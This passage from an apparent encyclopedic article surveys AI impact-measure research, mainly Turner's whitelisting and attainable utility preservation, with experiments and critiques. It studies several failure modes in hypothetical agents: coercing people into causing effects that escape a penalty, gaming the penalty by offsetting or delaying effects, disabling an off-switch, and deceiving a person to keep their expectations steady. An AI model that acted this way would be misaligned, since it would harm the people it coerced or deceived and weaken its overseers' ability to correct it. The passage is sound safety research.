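Turner replied that this was another case of clinginess. Suppose the whitelist permits sick → healthy. Curing people itself then incurs no penalty, but people who would have died go on living and break things, and the agent is penalized for those breakages. Turner therefore expected it to cure people of cancer and then put them in stasis. If the agent weren't penalized for what others do, it would have no reason to offset the cure.

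### Separating the agent's effects from other people's

On 30 June 2018, two weeks after the original post, Turner published a proposed solution. It treats other people as players who make their own choices, whereas whitelisting treated them like any other object. To simplify the problem, he assumed that the machine can identify every player and predict perfectly what each would do in any situation. He also assumed, initially, that someone has already supplied a good way to list effects.

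In a simplified version of his notation, H is the person's policy and M is the machine's. M₀ means the machine does nothing, and Mₜ means it follows its plan for t steps and then stops. H|M is what the person would do after seeing the machine carry out M. effects(H, M) is the set of all immediate and later results, and a minus sign between two sets removes from the first whatever is also in the second.

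**One choice each.** Turner's cartoon for this case shows a panel with two buttons. One razes a city for 0.001 units of utility, and the other does nothing. The machine should pay for whatever would not have happened had it done nothing:

effects(H, M) − effects(H, M₀)

This is the plain inaction baseline, and here it works.

**Many turns, with fixed options.** The players now act repeatedly, but no move changes which later moves are possible or what they do. The person can react, however. Say the robot cooks dinner, and someone in the house sees this, reaches for a wine glass and drops it. Had the robot done nothing, nobody would have touched the glass, so the plain baseline charges the robot for it. Turner's remedy is to let the person in the comparison act as if they had seen the robot cook:

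effects(H, M) − effects(H|M, M₀)

The person now drops the glass in both versions, and the robot pays nothing for it.

In the realistic case, there are many turns, and one move can make another possible. For example, the machine pushes a vase to the left, where the person can now break it, and the person decides to do so. In the comparison, the person makes the same movements, but the vase has never moved, so it survives. The machine is therefore penalized for the person's decision.

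Turner's answer was to have the machine run two simulations for each step of its plan, one in which it takes that step and then stops, and one in which it stops just before. The person behaves the same way in both, without reacting to that step. When the machine tests its push, the person leaves the vase alone in both simulations. When it tests the next step, the vase has already moved in both, and the person breaks it in both. The breakage therefore doesn't count as the machine's effect in either comparison.

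This version has a flaw of its own. Suppose the machine pushes a vase off a table and catches it, having known that it could. In the simulation where it pushes and then stops, the vase hits the floor, so the machine would pay for a breakage that never happens. Turner therefore kept only those effects that also occur, at the same time step, when the machine carries out the full plan. The complete rule amounts to

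effects(H, M) ∩ ⋃ₜ [effects(H|Mₜ₋₁, Mₜ) − effects(H|Mₜ₋₁, Mₜ₋₁)]

where ⋃ₜ collects the results from every step and ∩ keeps only what is in both sets.

| Does the machine pay for breakage? | Person reacts and drops a glass | Machine moves a vase, person breaks it | Machine pushes a vase and catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person's reaction held fixed | No | Yes | No |
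| Step by step, without the final check | No | No | Yes |
| Step by step, with the final check | No | No | No |

The right answer is "no" in all three columns, and only the complete rule gives it. The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of people. Turner was fairly confident that he could apply the rule to both versions of whitelisting.

### Scapegoating

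The rule achieves this by treating everything a person does as that person's own doing, which also gives the machine a way to avoid penalties. For example, a robot that would be penalized heavily for demolishing a wall could threaten the householder until he demolishes it. When the robot tests the threat, the simulated householder does not react. At the next step, the threat has already been made in both simulations, so the wall comes down in both and the robot receives no penalty for it.

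Turner immediately saw the problem of scapegoating, in which an agent escapes the penalty by getting others to cause the effects it wants. He said that an agent able to affect people only through what they observe can threaten them with terrible outcomes, while one that can reach them physically can coerce them more directly. He doubted that an extra penalty for eliminating people would help, because other kinds of coercion would remain. He asked how a rule without built-in human values could distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who sees the agent do something and decides to break a vase.

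Turner concluded that the difficulty came more from the problem than from his formula. Holding a machine responsible for everything that follows from its actions gives it a reason to take away other people's freedom to act, while never holding it responsible for other people's choices is safe only if nobody can corrupt those people. Impact measures seemed to him to fall on a continuum between these two approaches.

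The repaired rule does much better on Demski's test. A machine with good goals seems to keep them, and would guard objects from other people only as far as its own plans required. But a machine with bad goals stays about as dangerous as before, because it can work through people. Turner became slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise solution that avoids difficult judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. He guessed that such a solution, if one existed, might resemble the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among the players according to their average contributions.

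A commenter questioned whether a machine penalized for human reactions would put people in stasis. Stasis is itself a very large effect, so the machine might prefer to leave people alone. Turner did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset.

### Delayed effects

The same commenter found what looked like a second gap. If the baseline moves forward at every step, it soon includes whatever the machine has set in motion. A machine could put a vase on a conveyor belt and receive no penalty when the vase fell off the end several steps later, because by then the fall would happen whether the machine acted or not. The whitelist could forbid putting vases on belts, but in a vase factory belts normally carry them to the next stage. The designer would therefore need accurate causal knowledge of every task. The machine could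 also cause changes through butterfly effects too subtle for anyone to model.

Turner agreed that this was true of the post as written, but he had meant both simulations to continue indefinitely at every step. When the machine tests the move that puts the vase on the belt, the vase eventually breaks in one simulation and survives in the other, so the machine is penalized for the breakage exactly once. This solves the conveyor belt problem but assumes perfect prediction. Turner agreed that modeling butterfly effects was a lot to ask, and said he had wanted to solve the problem without practical limits first and see where that led.

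He also raised a problem with the plain inaction baseline that his own rule seemed to avoid. If an advanced AI did nothing, its designers would probably decide it was broken and try another version, so the baseline would include whatever that version did. People usually imagine instead that everyone would carry on with their lives.

### Whether a well-informed agent needs an impact measure

One commenter doubted that avoiding side effects would matter in the long run. The commenter argued that people will ask AI systems to make money or win a war, and that such tasks unavoidably have many side effects. The AI would need a detailed model of human values to choose among those side effects, and it could then use the same model for simpler tasks, without a separate penalty.

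Turner agreed that a fully aligned agent doesn't need an impact measure. But designers may not know whether their agent is fully aligned, so they might want one for the same reason they want an off switch. He also thought that extreme solutions tend to have large side effects, so a good measure would limit the damage from a mistaken goal. Scapegoating is a serious problem for this defense, because a backup matters most when the agent's goals are wrong, which is also when the agent has a reason to act through people.

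One of the people who wrote the house-building example Turner had quoted suggested using cause and effect to separate wanted consequences from unwanted ones. The family's better life results from having the house, but the demolition of a neighbor's house does not. An AI could list the effects of a plan, score them, and check that nothing important remained unexplained. This would require a reliable way to translate the AI's model of the world into human concepts, and the proposer admitted to shifting most of the difficulty to that translation.

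The commenter replied that the scoring would still require a full account of human values. For example, it would have to allow an AI to make money by inventing and selling useful gadgets, but not by robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme or selling gadgets that catch fire. The author thought a more cautious rule might be enough, because people who don't trust an AI to make a decision may want it neither to cause an outcome nor to prevent it.

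## From object changes to the ability to achieve goals, September 2018 to 2026

Turner took the trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating as strong evidence that no simple idea lay behind the word "impact", and he worried that it left him with nothing more to work on. By September 2018 he had changed his mind and decided that the problem came from measuring effects on the world at all.

Turner began by listing sixteen properties that an impact measure should have if people were to trust it in an arbitrarily powerful agent. One was independence from ontology, meaning that two agents that describe the world differently but do the same things, with the same results, should calculate roughly the same impact. His example of a measure without this property was one that counts changes in object identities, as whitelisting does.

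The measure should also avoid clinginess and scapegoating, and should not depend on human values. Turner reasoned that people need impact measures in case their attempts to give an AI human values fail. A measure that relied on those values could fail at the same time.

### Attainable utility preservation

Later that month, Turner proposed that impact is change in the ability to achieve goals. An agent's attainable utility for a goal is how well it could achieve that goal from its current situation. He compared utility to the dollars someone has, and attainable utility to the dollars they could earn within a year by acting as well as possible.

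Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing its attainable utility across a range of goals, called the auxiliary goals. For n of them, the simple form of the penalty is

Penalty(a) = (1/n) Σᵤ |Qᵤ(a) − Qᵤ(∅)|

where Qᵤ(a) is the attainable utility for goal u after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

u_A − Penalty / (N × ImpactUnit)

where u_A is the score for its main goal, between 0 and 1. ImpactUnit is the penalty for some small reference act, such as making one paperclip, and N is the agent's budget, counted in such acts. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1.

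In Turner's example, an agent stands next to a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can knock over the bucket, which paints a square of floor, or enter the closet and stay there permanently. Its main goal is a painted square. The budget N is 1 and ImpactUnit is 0.5.

| | Do nothing | Knock over paint | Enter closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable: square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
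| Attainable: agent in closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable: agent outside closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Main goal achieved | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | **1/2** | −1 |

The agent paints the square and then does nothing. A whitelisting agent could enter the closet without penalty, because no object there changes class. AUP could also detect the wiped hard drive that whitelisting missed, if one of the auxiliary goals depended on the data.

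The penalty covers gains as well as losses. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a person is about to switch it off, and it has three auxiliary goals, each to stand on a different square. Once it is off, it can achieve none of them. Disabling the switch would make all three attainable in the 95% of cases where it would otherwise be switched off, so the penalty is 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling. The agent can gain at most 1 from its main goal, so it leaves the switch alone.

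Turner's full version covers every computable goal and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. He argued that an action that changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal must also change how well it can achieve at least one other goal, so every useful action is penalized. This is not guaranteed when the measure uses only a short list of auxiliary goals.

### What happens to clinginess

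AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so the agent has no reason to take the sushi away from the diner. The penalty also doesn't depend on who is to blame for a change. A robot that threatens a householder into demolishing a wall is penalized because the threat changes what the robot can achieve afterwards.

People's reactions remain a problem. The dinner guests' breakages may still count towards the robot's penalty for cooking, and the robot can lower that penalty by locking the cupboard first. Turner listed this kind of clinginess among the known ways to game AUP. Others were delaying an effect until after the period the penalty covers, and setting up in advance a chain of events that would cancel the effect.

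His answer was an extra rule called intent verification, which adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that does not make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Locking the cupboard does not help with dinner, so the rule would forbid it. Turner expected the rule to stop most such tricks, but he had no proof and reported no test. He also saw that actions must be divided into small steps for the rule to work, since a trick could be hidden inside a single broad action such as "go to the store and buy food".

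Turner judged that AUP met all sixteen of his requirements, though a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". He ticked "plausibly efficient" but said he didn't know how to make the method practical while keeping its other properties. He also used the agent's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability, which is what people care about. As a result, AUP can miss harm to people that doesn't affect the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals.

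Turner suggested setting the budget by starting with a small N and raising it until the agent became useful. Demski objected that this invited greedy people to keep raising it. Turner agreed, but he knew of no automatic way to find a safe level that didn't depend on human values.

### The grid-world tests

Turner tried AUP in seven small worlds. Four were familiar: the pushed box, the vase in the way, the sushi, and the vase on the conveyor belt. In the other three, the agent had to avoid running over a dog, break an obstacle only if a building was on fire, and leave its off-switch working even though it would be shut down before it reached its goal. An agent that planned ahead with a simulator did well in all seven. A version based on Q-learning failed the off-switch test because it could compare only one step of waiting at a time.

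He also predicted how older measures would do. Without configuration, he expected whitelisting to pass only the vase test. It would fail the sushi test because an empty list penalizes sushi → eaten sushi, which gives the agent a reason to take the plate away. With a properly filled list, he expected whitelisting to pass every test except the box and the off-switch. It would fail the box test because it penalizes changes from one kind of object to another, and a box stuck in a corner is still a box. The off-switch failure is less obvious, since a whitelist could leave out working switch → disabled switch, and Turner did not explain it. He expected relative reachability to fail only the off-switch test.

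These were predictions, and the worlds were very simple. Someone told Turner that such tests were like demonstrating a machine's intelligence with tic-tac-toe. The auxiliary goals were only to reach particular board states, so in these tests AUP was essentially a generalized form of relative reachability.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) made a stricter comparison. They drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, each of which gave every state a score between 0 and 1. They divided the penalty by the agent's total attainable utility when it did nothing, then multiplied the result by a weight λ, normally 0.67. All the agents in the table except the two marked as Q-learning had perfect models of their worlds and planned nine steps ahead.

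| Agent | Box | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with Q-learning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
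| AUP, penalizing losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In the last world, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone. The agent that used the starting state as its baseline went out of its way to stop the pallet.

The off-switch result for Q-learning comes from a delay. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down.

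The random goals worked surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues needed only about five in the box world, which suggested to them that the same kinds of damage interfere with most goals. But they expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. If they were right, the table mainly supports those two design choices and gives little reason to measure goals rather than reachable states.

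### The case against world state

Turner came to think that his sixteen requirements had set the wrong target. He wrote that people who argued about a requirement were really arguing about whether it would lead to good results, and that each might have different results in mind. He wanted to look instead at how designers get an AI to do what they want after several corrections. An agent can ruin this process by putting what the designers want out of reach or by gaining enough power to prevent the corrections. He later added a note to the list saying he no longer endorsed that way of grading impact measures and directing readers to his next project.

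*Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a sequence of fifteen posts begun in July 2019, covers what impact is, how agents affect one another, and how to limit an agent's impact. The post most relevant to whitelisting is *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), from October.

Turner opened an exercise there with a view he said he had held early the previous year, that impact is closely related to change in object identities. He gave readers three minutes to find cases where this rule conflicted with their intuitions. His own list included losing his keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical test, losing much of his memory and having his heart broken. None of these requires an object to turn into another kind of object. Conversely, jumbling stars that nobody could ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously but leave nobody worse off.

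Two thought experiments extend the argument to any measure based on the state of the world.

1. Someone who has no idea what anything is made of receives a bonus of $20,000. Turner predicted that it would feel just as important to them as it would to someone who knows physics. The sense of impact therefore does not seem to depend on the details of an ontology.
2. Someone reads a physics book and concludes that love cannot exist because there are only particles. If impact were a fixed function of the world, independent of how people describe it, this crisis should leave their sense of impact alone. Turner remembered that during a crisis of his own he had been unsure what was a big deal, and that the feeling returned to normal afterwards.

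Turner argued that people judge an event by how it changes their ability to get what they want. Learning about quarks rarely affects that ability, but a person who no longer knows whether anything is valuable cannot judge that ability. He called the prevalence of vases, the field's standard example, "a symptom of an incorrect frame" and admitted that his whitelisting post had helped spread the example.

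Both experiments rely on introspection about human feelings, and it doesn't follow that a machine should compute the same thing. Filan asked why Turner had not started from cases in which an AI might do damage and looked for what they had in common, instead of analyzing the English word "impact". Turner replied that this was mostly a choice of presentation. He said that people's intuitions about impact were clear and led to the behavior he wanted, while discussions of test cases tended to mix up several concerns.

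Another reader pointed out that an AI would need detailed knowledge of human values to calculate impact in this sense, whereas changes in state seem easier to measure. Barnett answered that slightly wrong auxiliary goals should do much less harm than a slightly wrong main goal. Turner added that the theory only described why people find things important, and that the method he favored would not require learning human values.

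A third objection was that people's goals refer to their own picture of the world, which may contain things that don't exist. Someone may want the ghosts in their house to be happy. An AI that preserves how well this person expects to do could deceive them. Turner accepted this and gave a worse case, in which a person is about to realize that they are driving towards a cliff. The realization would lower their expectations, so the AI distracts them. He conceded that the formulas were not good enough to serve as an explicit objective. AUP was meant to avoid this problem by penalizing actions that take away people's power, without asking the AI to preserve their expectations.

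One reader gave whitelisting some support by arguing that any useful agent's model of the world already leaves out what doesn't matter. The agent will ignore the air it displaces and pay attention to people if they affect its plans, so changes in its model could serve as an impact measure. This would deal with the jumbled stars. But the model would give weight to whatever matters for the agent's own goal, and side effects are by definition things its task did not call for, so the model may leave them out.

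### A larger test

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbors they have. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). At the time, they thought AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, where a task can have billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colors, but it could also damage green patterns that the reward ignored. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

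The AUP agent had one auxiliary goal. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, and then trained on its task with the penalty. The baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without the penalty.

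| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | Similar | About 75% |

These tests used the environments the agents had trained in. In a separate experiment with a new environment for every episode, some versions of AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO without losing reward.

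An agent given a crude penalty for differences from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random cells, but it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. It did well on side effects partly because the side-effect score, like the penalty, counts changes to cells. The test therefore does not settle whether changes to objects are the wrong thing to measure, though it does show that AUP can protect particular objects without a list of them.

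Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, though more goals had helped in the small worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. When they raised the penalty's weight too far, the agent stopped moving. Like whitelisting, AUP does not make training itself safe.

### Doubts about the whole family

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) examined impact measures, including AUP, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and argued that a measure of size alone cannot distinguish good effects from bad ones. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each unit of waste. It chooses a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. A heavier penalty shuts the plant down, and a lighter one still allows the toxic waste. AUP's designers could choose auxiliary goals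 that reflect which effects matter, but they would again have to specify what they value.

AUP's comparison with doing nothing causes further problems. When an agent opens the front door to go shopping, AUP penalizes it for the vase inside that the wind will knock over if the door stays open. Closing the door does not remove this penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it. Similarly, an agent that wants to jump must imagine jumping and then doing nothing, without trying to land. In a chaotic environment, almost every action leads to a different future, so an agent that predicts these differences well may find that every action has a large penalty.

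Lindner and colleagues suggested that an agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. This would make impact measures more like the Michigan method, in which the agent asks before changing a feature.

Shah thought it would be hard for an impact measure to be objective, in the sense of not depending on human values, while also ruling out any catastrophe and leaving the AI able to do useful things. He expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two aims that researchers had not yet faced. Turner thought these three aims were about right. Whitelisting gives up some objectivity by having people choose the demonstrations, which lets it permit useful work such as washing plates.

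### Later revisions and uses

Turner later added a warning to his original AUP post, saying he had written as if a reward function specified an agent's goals, which he now considered a serious misconception. He had come to think that reward mainly determines how strongly each experience changes the system during training. A system trained with a penalty may learn habits that avoid the penalty without aiming to keep it low.

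The warning applies equally to whitelisting, which also subtracts a penalty from reward. It weakens both the claim that the method would protect vases and the prediction that a trained agent would lock up the cups, because both assume an agent that pursues its reward. Both still apply to an agent that plans by calculating the penalized score, as Turner's planning agents did.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses AUP as one part of a larger design. It gives an agent five scores: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact and doing its task. It weights them so that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure on any of the other four. The low-impact score adapts AUP to an agent that cannot see the whole world state. In its single-step form, it compares the agent's expectations for several auxiliary scores before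 and after an action. Whitelisting also compares beliefs before and after an action, so Demski's worry about penalizing an agent for learning may apply here too.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati replaced AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers. AUP offered no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, so they adjusted it as harmful outcomes occurred.
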